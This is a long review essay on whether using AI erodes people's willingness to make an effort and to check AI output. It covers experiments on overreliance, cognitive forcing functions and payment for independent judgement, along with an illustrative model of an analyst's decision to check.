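| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
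| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The first experiment is the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could use it to pass. This excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the group that worked alone, which left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. The later experiments fixed the problem by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping shrank enough that chance could easily explain it. A weighted average of the second and third experiments gives a d of about 0.17 (0.03 to 0.32). That figure is rough because the two results differ considerably, but it is about as large as the gain in Clay's online experiments, in the opposite direction.

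How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, and the group without AI skipped 7%. Learned industriousness would predict this, since people who took hints still had to work for their solutions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the study, even though the groups did about equally well on the first test.

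Several other explanations fit the skipping about as well as learned industriousness does:

- **Practice.** People who worked alone had just solved a dozen fraction problems, so the last three were probably easier for them. This is less convincing for reading comprehension, where five practice questions are unlikely to teach much and the gap was largest.
- **Saved time.** Everyone earned the same however they did, so each skip brought the end of the study closer. People who had got used to finishing a problem in seconds may have decided that several minutes on one was a bad deal.
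- **Contrast.** Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder by comparison. Losing the assistant without warning may also have been annoying. The other group in the later experiments lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen or general advice on taking tests.

Boredom could have affected people with or without AI, since solving twelve problems by hand is tedious and so is asking for twelve answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do, which would make them give up for lack of confidence.

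These explanations make different predictions. If the work only seems harder in contrast with the AI's easy answers, the effect should fade as the memory of those answers does. The effects of practice and saved time shouldn't reach unrelated tasks. If learned industriousness is the explanation, people who had used AI for fractions should also give up sooner on unrelated tasks such as anagrams. All three experiments tested people immediately, on the task the AI had just helped with, and none measured how the work felt.

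### Choosing AI again when it saves no time

People who have just used AI also tend to choose it again. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,691 people small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, across three preregistered studies. In the last study, some people did two tasks with a chatbot and others did two alone, and then everyone chose whether to use the chatbot for two more easy tasks. Those who started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone.

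People who had been rewarded for low effort should show this pattern. But the AI was still available, so the study doesn't show whether people would have tried less hard without it. A mistaken belief about how much time AI saves would explain the choices equally well. In another study, people expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about eight. On the easy tasks it made them ten seconds slower, partly because writing the prompt took so long. People who had just used the chatbot were more likely to think it was faster, so using it did not correct the belief.

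Some people may have accepted a slower method partly because it was easier. When Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, those with AI rated the tasks 0.62 points less effortful on a seven-point scale.

It is also unclear which group changed. In the first study, people who were free to choose from the start used AI for 38% of easy tasks. If that is a fair baseline, doing two tasks with AI raised later use by about 6 percentage points, and doing two tasks alone lowered it by about 10. The comparison is loose because the studies had different participants and procedures, but it suggests that working alone may have had the larger effect, by teaching people that the easy tasks were easy.

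### Enjoyment with the assistant at hand

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and they rated the session 11% more enjoyable than the other students did. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay without help. The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test (p = 0.068), and graders rated their essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. They should have done worse if easy results spoiled people's appetite for work.

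The study did not measure persistence, and students had a chance of a prize for good work. Still, students who had lost the will to make an effort would probably not have written better essays. Based on chat logs, Contractor and Reyes also classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as handing the work over to it. That 9% had better essays in the first session but no advantage in the second.

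One result from the same experiment fits learned industriousness better. Right after the study period, students took a short test with no help allowed. Students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules (p = 0.003). Eisenberger and Masterson's students cheated less after hard problems, so the theory predicts more cheating after an easy session. But the AI group also had ChatGPT open and logged in, and a proctor had just told them they could use it. No one in either group broke the rules a week later, so opportunity explains the result at least as well.

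People enjoyed creative work less when they did it with AI. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), about 200 people rated their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the work for its own sake, at 4.93 for work they did alone and 4.08 for work they did with AI. Extrinsic motivation, such as the desire for rewards, fell by less than half as much. The researchers suggest that people value the creative process itself, and AI takes over much of it.

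The two findings may be compatible. When students face a confusing new subject, an AI can remove the confusion, which few people enjoy. In creative work, it may remove the part they like. The most interesting part of the analyst's job is probably working out what the company report means, and the AI does that, leaving the analyst to check the debt figure. If so, the analyst could come to like the job less without feeling any differently about effort. Neither study measured enjoyment once people stopped using the AI, so they cannot show whether any change in enjoyment lasts.

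### Does AI remove the effort or move it?

The hypothesis assumes that working with AI takes little effort, but people at work may just spend their effort elsewhere. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and rated how much effort each kind of thinking took compared with doing the task without AI. In their written answers, they described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it. The table gives their ratings for three of the survey's six kinds of thinking, calculated from the published counts and excluding tasks where people said the question didn't apply.

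| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation took more effort with AI four times as often as recall did, so some effort does move to checking. But in most cases evaluation, like recall, took less effort. Lee and colleagues point out that this could mean either that AI made the same thinking easier or that people did less of it. The second possibility is worrying for evaluation, because AI output is something new to evaluate, and less effort may mean that people accepted it as is.

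The confidence results support that reading. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds that a person reported thinking critically about the task. Confidence in their own ability to evaluate the output was associated with odds about a third higher. These are correlations in self-reports, and people who trust an AI may be using it for tasks where it deserves trust.

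The survey also asked why people thought critically. The most common reason was to avoid bad outcomes, given by 116 of the 319 people, followed by improving the quality of the work (74). Both reasons count towards V, the value of fixing an error, in the inequality for checking. Only 13 people mentioned developing their skills, which counts towards w because it is worth something even when the output turns out to be right. Enjoyment was not among the main reasons that Lee and colleagues identified. Reasons for not thinking critically included trust in or reliance on the AI (83 people) and lack of time (44). One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and could not stop to think about each result.

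So the survey only partly answers the hypothesis. People who verify what an AI tells them are still working, and on Eisenberger's theory they could learn to value that work if something good followed it. But most of these checks would find nothing, and the reward, a finished task, would have come at least as quickly without them.

### When effort stops making a difference

People may also lose interest in effort because it no longer affects the result. In learned helplessness, people or animals find that nothing they do changes what happens to them, and they stop trying even when trying would work. At the APS symposium in May 2026, Marcin Bukowski, Jakub Michalik and Wiktor Soral gave a talk on helplessness titled "Devaluation of Effort". AI use resembles helplessness in that effort makes little difference, but helplessness usually follows bad events that people can't prevent, while the AI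 user gets good results whatever they do.

Programming students described something similar in *"Why Put in This Much Effort?"* (2026). Many still wanted to work hard, and some saw learning through effort as part of who they were, but their effort felt less worthwhile when a faster route was always available. Some enjoyed solving problems less, or felt less accomplished, when AI shortened the process. Just knowing AI existed affected others, because classmates could get similar results with less work or because they doubted programming skills would stay valuable.

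Learned industriousness cannot easily explain the effect of merely knowing about AI, because it requires people to have been rewarded for low effort themselves. The theory of Shenhav and colleagues can explain the effect without any change in how effort feels. If the essay will be good anyway, effort adds a burden and no benefit, so the best choice is to make none. Contractor and Reyes use the same idea in a model of their students, in which someone who lets AI write the essay has less reason to read or write, and so learns less.

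The two explanations predict different behavior once the AI is gone. People who stopped trying only because effort made no difference should start again as soon as they notice that it does, while people who came to find effort itself less attractive should stay reluctant for a while. The extra skipping in Liu's experiments fits the second explanation a little better, but three problems gave people little time to adjust. Pay also did not depend on the answers, so effort never made much difference in that study.

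The analyst may learn from checking that effort is pointless, since 97 checks in 100 leave the memo unchanged. People may also feel that they couldn't find an error if there were one. In Lee's survey, 58 people described obstacles to inspecting the AI's output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Such obstacles mean a low d in the inequality, where d is the chance that a check finds an error. A tool that rewarded effort would not raise d.

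### Lost skills and the feedback loop

In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) make the broadest case that AI use erodes the willingness to work. They define friction as the difficulty people meet while pursuing a goal, and argue that a moderate amount helps people learn and gives their work meaning, while too much overwhelms them. They cite Eisenberger for the claim that people learn to value work when the process is rewarded and not just the product, and add that easy outcomes disrupt this learning. They fear a vicious cycle in which AI replaces effort in some area of life, people become less motivated to try in that area, and they depend on AI even more.

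The article is a commentary and contains no new data. Its evidence on motivation comes mostly from research on effort without AI. It cites one finding about AI users that is relevant to the value of effort, that people see prose they wrote themselves as more meaningful than prose ChatGPT helped them write. But that is a judgement about the product, and the other findings about AI users' own work concern memory, skills and performance, not whether people became less willing to make an effort. The argument is also less alarming for checking than for other work. Zohar and colleagues don't object to washing machines, because they distinguish useful friction from tedium that offers little learning or meaning. Matching a debt figure to a footnote may well count as tedium. They also expect AI to do less harm to people who have already learned to persevere. On that view, it would harm an analyst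 with twenty years' experience less than a trainee who has never read a company report unaided.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, are more cautious. They separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as working memory. Skills need practice, so people who hand a task to AI will probably lose some of their skill at it. In one study they describe, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the next three months. Basic abilities seem harder to change. In years of research, improvements from brain training have rarely spread beyond the trained task, and Cash and colleagues think any damage from AI may be just as narrow.

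Willingness to make an effort is neither a skill nor a basic ability, and Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's dispositions towards thinking as an open question. But a taste for effort might transfer to other tasks as poorly as the abilities people practise in brain training. If so, easy summaries won't make the analyst lazy in general, and paying people for hard sums won't make them diligent checkers.

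Losing a skill could reduce checking even if the person's taste for effort stayed the same. Suppose that after a year of reading summaries, the analyst takes 50% longer to find a figure in the notes and catches 40% of errors instead of 60%. Then c is 1.5 and d is 0.4, and a check becomes worthwhile when the chance of error reaches 37.5%, up from 16.7%. Lowering w to −0.5 changes this threshold less.

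Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, express the relationship between skill, effort and AI as a mathematical model. A worker's total input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a)

where e is effort, s is skill, a is the level of AI assistance, and h grows with both s and a. Output rises with x, but by less and less, and each unit of effort has a fixed cost. The worker therefore adds effort until another unit is no longer worth its cost, which happens at the same total input however much of it comes from AI. Suppose that total is 10, and that h is simply s + a. Someone with a skill of 4 puts in 6 units of effort alone, but only 3 with an AI that contributes 3. The output is the same either way, and it improves only when the AI contributes so much that the worker makes no effort at all.

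In the long run, skill depends on past effort, so the worker who now puts in 3 units instead of 6 gradually loses skill. Aouad and colleagues prove that better AI can then lower average output, sometimes by a lot. They also prove that if an unreliable AI's good answers improve but it fails as often as before, people put in less effort, and the harm from failures can outweigh the gain from better answers. The analyst is in a similar position when summaries become better written but no more accurate.

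But the loop partly corrects itself. If the worker's skill falls from 4 to 3, reaching 10 takes 4 units of effort instead of 3, so people who lose skill work harder. The loop alone doesn't create a vicious cycle, which arises in the model when people differ in how well they handle the AI's mistakes. Skilled people may then put in more effort than unskilled people and gain more skill, while the others fall behind and the population splits into groups.

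Learned industriousness would add a second way for the cycle to start, though this is conjecture, because the model assumes that how unpleasant people find effort never changes. If easy rewards made effort more unpleasant, the worker might settle for a total input of 8 instead of 10. Effort would then fall from 6 to 4 without AI, and from 3 to 1 with it. That is a drop of one-third for the unaided worker and two-thirds for the AI user, whose remaining effort probably includes the checking. Aouad and colleagues suggest that designers could make AI tools slightly harder to use, so that people keep working and monitoring the output.

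## What happens when AI tools ask their users for more effort?

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already testing AI tools deliberately made a little harder to use, as Aouad and colleagues suggest. Some experiments made people think before they could accept an answer, and others paid them for thinking. The participants worked with AI advice, so the results are direct evidence about overreliance. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could learn to enjoy checking, because nearly all the experiments ended when the prompts or payments did.

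### Forcing people to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about it, like the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors use. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. They asked 199 online workers to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in photographs of meals and swap it for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI offered a suggestion and an explanation, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared straight away. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it.

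The table shows what people did when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown straight away | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Designs that forced people to put in more effort cut overreliance on the AI by a quarter, but people with no AI still did nearly twice as well on the meals where its advice was wrong. Across all the meals, people got 57% of ingredients right with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones, so the forcing designs probably led them to reject some good advice along with the bad.

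Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not trust them significantly less, want to use them significantly less, or find the task harder. The evidence is mainly a correlation across individuals, in which those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation would be expected with any design, since people who trust an AI would both follow it and rate it highly.

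A forcing function changes the inequality for checking by removing the easiest alternative, not by making a check more valuable. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses little by thinking in the meantime.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

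The effect also depends on the kind of question the tool asks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental workload. Asking both questions seemed to work no better and may have done harm.

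Yet people rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by surveying its users would pick the less effective one. More encouragingly, the result suggests that a good prompt need not feel like more work. But Ghosh and colleagues' prompts concerned a plan, and an analyst can question a plan without opening the notes to the company report.

### Paying people for their own judgement

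Payment leaves people free to accept the AI's answer but makes it less attractive. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model much like the inequality for checking. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem takes effort that costs λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the human are right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

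P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6, a wrong one costs 4 and the effort costs 1. The person should then accept the AI's answer even when their own would be up to 10 percentage points more likely to be right. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for solving the problem correctly without the AI, and the condition becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The bias towards the AI disappears when the bonus θ equals λ / P_H, which is 1.25 for someone who is right 80% of the time. The model has no equivalent of w, the value of the effort itself. If people came to value the effort, λ would shrink and they would need a smaller bonus or none, but this is conjecture.

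To test the bonus, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's guess. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. People accepted the AI's guess without trying to solve the image 51% of the time in the first group, 13% in the second and 20% in the third.

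Much of the extra effort in the second group may have been faked. In 45% of cases, its members chose to solve the image and then gave the same answer as the AI, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest, since the AI was often right, but several participants wrote that they chose to "solve" images only to collect the money. The third group's rate was lower (32%), but its members also reported a heavier mental workload and finished fewer images.

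It is doubtful that the bonuses improved decisions. Accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat one and 65.3% with the targeted one, and Holstein and colleagues call both differences highly significant. But the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in a group, a gap that small normally gives a t-statistic near 0.5, and theirs are 5 and 6. Their weighting of the data probably treated the sample as far larger than it was. The fall in reliance is more than 1.3 standard deviations, so it would be significant in any reasonable analysis.

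In other experiments, researchers paid people for right answers (performance-contingent reward) instead of independent ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In their third study, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

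But more than half of them still followed the wrong advice. The rewarded group also did better on a puzzle that everyone attempted without the chatbot (64% against 42%), so the rewards probably made people more careful in general rather than warier of AI in particular. Shaw and Nave gave money and feedback together, so their results can't show which one caused the improvement.

Money alone has less effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always say "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost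 money if they said "I don't know". The table gives the results of the third study, of 843 people, in which those with money at stake saw a reminder before every question.

| Condition | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

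With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and answered more questions correctly. But they still did worse than unpaid people without AI. The participants couldn't look up the answers, so at best they could distrust the AI, which is easier than checking it. Their confidence is more worrying. In the second study, people who had the AI and money at stake were on average 74% sure of their answers but got 17% right. Someone who is 74% sure expects to gain about 5 cents by answering, but at 17% accuracy they lose about 7 on average.

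In the inequality for checking, payment raises V, the value of fixing an error, but that does little for people who greatly underestimate p, the chance of an error. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered paid raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. The offer neither raised their overall accuracy nor reduced their overreliance, although they seemed to do better on harder items. A threshold bonus gives little reason for extra care to people who expect to pass easily or to miss by a long way, which may explain part of the difference.

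### Do people notice when an AI is unreliable?

People might correct their guess at p through experience if they found out when the AI was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The AI argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

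When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time, and an unhelpful AI that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which to trust. Participants trusted the AI a good deal at first, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

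Feedback this quick is rare at work. If the analyst copies a wrong debt figure into a memo, weeks may pass before anyone notices, if anyone does. The analyst can get feedback sooner by checking the summary against the notes. But a good model's summaries will mostly be right, and in these experiments that kind of track record made people rely on the model more. Frequent checking could therefore teach the analyst, quite reasonably, to check less.

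### Who resists wrong advice?

People high in need for cognition, who tend to enjoy hard thinking, do better in most of these experiments. They were best at resisting persuasion in Jones and colleagues' study. In Shaw and Nave's study, their accuracy depended modestly less on whether the chatbot was right. Across its three experiments combined, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. A higher score on need for cognition reduced that ratio by about a sixth, while greater trust in AI nearly tripled it.

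Forcing functions also seem to help people high in need for cognition more. When the AI in Buçinca and colleagues' study was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among these people. Among people low in need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. However, both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for the high group and from 9% to 26% for the low group. In the psychiatric study, the forcing designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition.

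It is plausible that a forcing function can make anyone stop but can't make them think hard. If so, tools that require effort work least well for the people who most need to learn to enjoy it. Rewarding effort might still help them, since students with a weak work ethic gained the most from Eisenberger and Shank's training.

### Checking when nobody requires it

None of the experiments so far counted checks that people could have skipped without losing anything. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) is closer to the analyst's situation. Participants answered questions with an AI's help and could choose to open its links or search the internet, and the researchers logged every click. The displays marked the AI's uncertainty at different levels of detail, from the whole answer down to single words or parts of words, and the level of detail changed how much people checked.

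People who saw a single level of uncertainty for the whole answer checked less when the AI was right than when it was wrong, as a designer would want. With another version of the display, some people said they had less reason to check, and one explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information. The level of detail that made people agree with the AI most was not the one that made them check least. Agreement and checking are therefore separate measures, and most of the payment studies measured only agreement.

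These displays probably worked by changing people's estimate of p. They can therefore help the analyst choose which footnote to check, but they would give no reason to check an answer that the AI marked as certain.

A gentler approach is to show users the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (2026) describes a tool for food scientists that shows a graph of the evidence an AI has retrieved and reveals the AI's answer only on request. In a small study, one participant inspected the graph before revealing the answer, as the designers intended. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the reveal button. The designers left open whether people would get used to the delay and start clicking straight through it, which seems the most likely way for the tool to fail over months of use.

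### Burdensome, and worth it

The closest thing to an effort paradox in people's use of AI comes from an experiment on investing. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants in random order. RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when people pressed a button. ExtendAI prompted people to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its own comments inserted.

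| Measure | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Workload (out of 100) | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Satisfied with the decision after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Would use something like it | 76% | 86% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

ExtendAI took about twice as long as RecommendAI, mostly because people spent more than eight minutes writing. One participant called this "just annoying", and another found it "somewhat cumbersome". But some thought it had made them reflect or had left them more in control, and one said "no pain, no gain". Their portfolios became slightly better spread across countries than with RecommendAI. Rogers, who worked on the study, presents the result in *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (2025) as an example of the effort paradox, because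 people found the writing a burden but valued having done it.

The label fits, but these people mostly valued what their effort produced. "No pain, no gain" treats the pain as something to put up with for the sake of the gain. However, some of the gains they described, such as understanding their own decision, did not depend on catching the AI in a mistake, so they count towards w. With 21 people and no significance tests, the differences in the table are only suggestive.

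ExtendAI also reverses the roles, so the person does the thinking and the AI checks it. One participant said that ExtendAI's comments needed only a "small check" because they built on reasoning that was already familiar. With RecommendAI, the same person wanted to verify every point and found it more work. Writing one's own view first may therefore make checking easier (a lower c) as well as more worthwhile. But the writing takes eight minutes, which would not be worth it for an analyst on a tight deadline.

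*Stop Writing for Me* (2026) has the most promising result on enjoyment. Actors wrote about the characters they were playing with an AI that asked them questions but refused to write for them. Their intrinsic motivation rose (p = 0.017) and they felt more confident about their acting. But their mental burden fell, so the questions may have made the writing easier instead of making hard work more attractive. The effect sizes and p-values imply a sample of fewer than 30 people.

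### After the prompt or the payment ends

*Stop Writing for Me* is also one of the few studies to examine what happened once the AI was gone. On average, the actors rated their tendency to recall its questions, or to ask themselves similar ones, at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint. The rating is self-reported and does not measure whether they still enjoyed the work. Nobody observed the actors forming a habit, though the designers describe a lasting one.

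None of the payment experiments continued after the payment stopped. The closest evidence on whether the effort would last comes from a group in Holstein and colleagues' study who could earn a bonus on only some images. Within the same five minutes, they accepted the AI's guess on 10% of the images with a bonus and 45% of those without. Working for the bonus evidently did not make them prefer working things out in general. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI was confident on the images without a bonus, and accepting its guess there was often sensible.

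Studies of learning have followed people for longer. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school maths students. Those who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored about 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. Those whose chatbot gave hints and withheld answers scored about the same as students who had no AI. Having to work for the answers protected their skills, but the exam didn't measure whether they would choose to make that effort.

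*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) studied 67 people over four weeks and found that their unaided judgement got worse. People judged news items before, during and after conversations with an AI that corrected their mistakes. The conversations helped while they lasted. But accuracy on new items that people judged alone straight afterwards fell by 7.7 percentage points with each step of the study, while accuracy on items judged before the conversations fell by 3.5. Tiredness could explain some of the difference, since the later items came at the end of each session. The AI gave people corrections without requiring them to work anything out, so the result is a warning about help that requires too little effort and does not count against tools that require more.

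The table sorts the experiments by what they measured.

| What the researchers measured | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Reliance on AI, or accuracy, while a prompt or payment applied | Buçinca and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues; Holstein and colleagues; Shaw and Nave; Marcoccia and colleagues; *Human-AI Complementarity* |
| Checks that people could skip | *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*; in a few users, *VArify* |
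| Opinions of the tool | Buçinca and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues; Reicherts and colleagues |
| Motivation for a task other than checking | *Stop Writing for Me* |
| Skills or habits on other tasks once the AI was gone | Bastani and colleagues' trial; *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*; *Stop Writing for Me* |
| Enjoyment of checking AI output | None found |
| Checking of AI output after a prompt or payment ended | None found |

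The proposal that users could come to like checking AI output depends on the last two rows. Researchers have shown that prompts and payments can reduce overreliance while they are in place, though not reliably, and that a few people value the effort an AI tool asks of them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people come to enjoy checking AI output or keep doing it without being asked.

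## How could an AI tool reward checking?

Any design for a tool that teaches people to like checking is therefore conjecture. The nearest thing to a published proposal is the essay on the effort paradox by Rogers, a researcher at University College London. She asks whether AI tools could reward students for making more effort, and makes five suggestions:

- Build tools that provoke critical thinking and tutor students individually.
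- Slow students down by taking them through a task in steps, some with AI and some without.
- Let students turn half-formed ideas into clear ones by going back and forth with an AI.
- Constrain the tool, for example with spoken prompts, so that students look at a problem from different perspectives.
- Make the AI a sparring partner that questions students and argues with them.

Rogers's group has built prototypes, such as a chatbot that asked teams open questions when they got stuck on a set of health charts. The teams had deeper discussions and came up with more hypotheses. But nobody has tested whether any of the five suggestions permanently changes people's attitude to effort. Rogers also leaves open whether making students more aware of the value of effort helps them learn.

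Another problem with the suggestions is that learned industriousness depends on rewarding effort. All five ask students for more effort, but none specifies a reward beyond the sense of accomplishment that Rogers hopes students will feel. An analyst who has just confirmed that a debt figure was right may not feel much accomplishment.

### Paying for the catch or for the check

A tool could reward the analyst for finding errors, or for checking well whether or not there was an error. An invented learning rule illustrates how much this matters. It is not Eisenberger's:

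w ← w + 0.1(r − w)

As in the inequality for checking, w is the value that the effort of checking has acquired, and r is the value of whatever reward follows a check. After each check, w moves a tenth of the way towards r. Suppose w starts at zero, a reward is worth 1, and the other invented values are the same as before (c = 1, d = 0.6, V = 10). If 5% of summaries contain errors, a check finds one 3% of the time. The table gives the average result after 20 checks.

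| What earns the reward | w after 20 checks | The analyst now checks when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every sound check | 0.88 | 2.0% |
| Half of the sound checks, at random | 0.44 | 9.3% |
| Only checks that find an error | 0.03 | 16.2% |

Rewarding every properly done check lowers the threshold from 16.7% to about 2%. Rewarding only found errors barely changes it, because that reward comes so rarely that the analyst learns almost nothing from it.

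A larger reward for each error doesn't solve this. If w stays at zero and an employer pays a bounty for each error caught, the bounty has to be worth more than 23 times the effort of one check when 5% of summaries contain an error, and more than 157 times when 1% do. At 1%, the analyst would earn the bounty once in 167 checks on average. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

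The rule overstates how well rewarding every check would work, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the reward fully makes up for the fifteen dull minutes, and w can never rise above the value of the reward. If a congratulatory message is worth only 0.2 to the analyst, w stops rising at 0.2 and the threshold stops falling at 13.3%. Second, the rule assumes that the analyst does the first 20 checks. An analyst with w at zero and a 5% error rate doesn't check at all, so the employer would have to require the first checks or promise a reward worth at least 0.7 for each.

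On the other hand, the rule is probably too pessimistic about what happens when the rewards stop. After 20 rewarded checks, the analyst would make three unrewarded ones, w would fall to 0.64, and checking would end. Under this rule, people who had earned only occasional rewards would give up even sooner, because their w would start lower. But in experiments, people and animals usually persist longer after occasional rewards than after constant ones. Finding an error once in 33 checks is an occasional reward, so it may sustain checking better than the table suggests. The analyst would still have to make dozens of checks before finding the first error, though, and people learn slowly from rare rewards.

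### Recognising a good check

A tool has to recognise good checks before it can reward them. Time spent on a page and links clicked are easy to record but also easy to fake. Some people in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues faked this kind of effort when they chose to "solve" an image and then repeated the AI's answer. The heart measurements from the laboratory studies would be harder to fake, but they require electrodes, which few people would want to wear at work.

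People can also make an honest effort to check and still do it badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects, while researchers recorded their actions, gaze and bodily responses. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. A tool that rewarded visible activity would have rewarded many of these people for useless checks.

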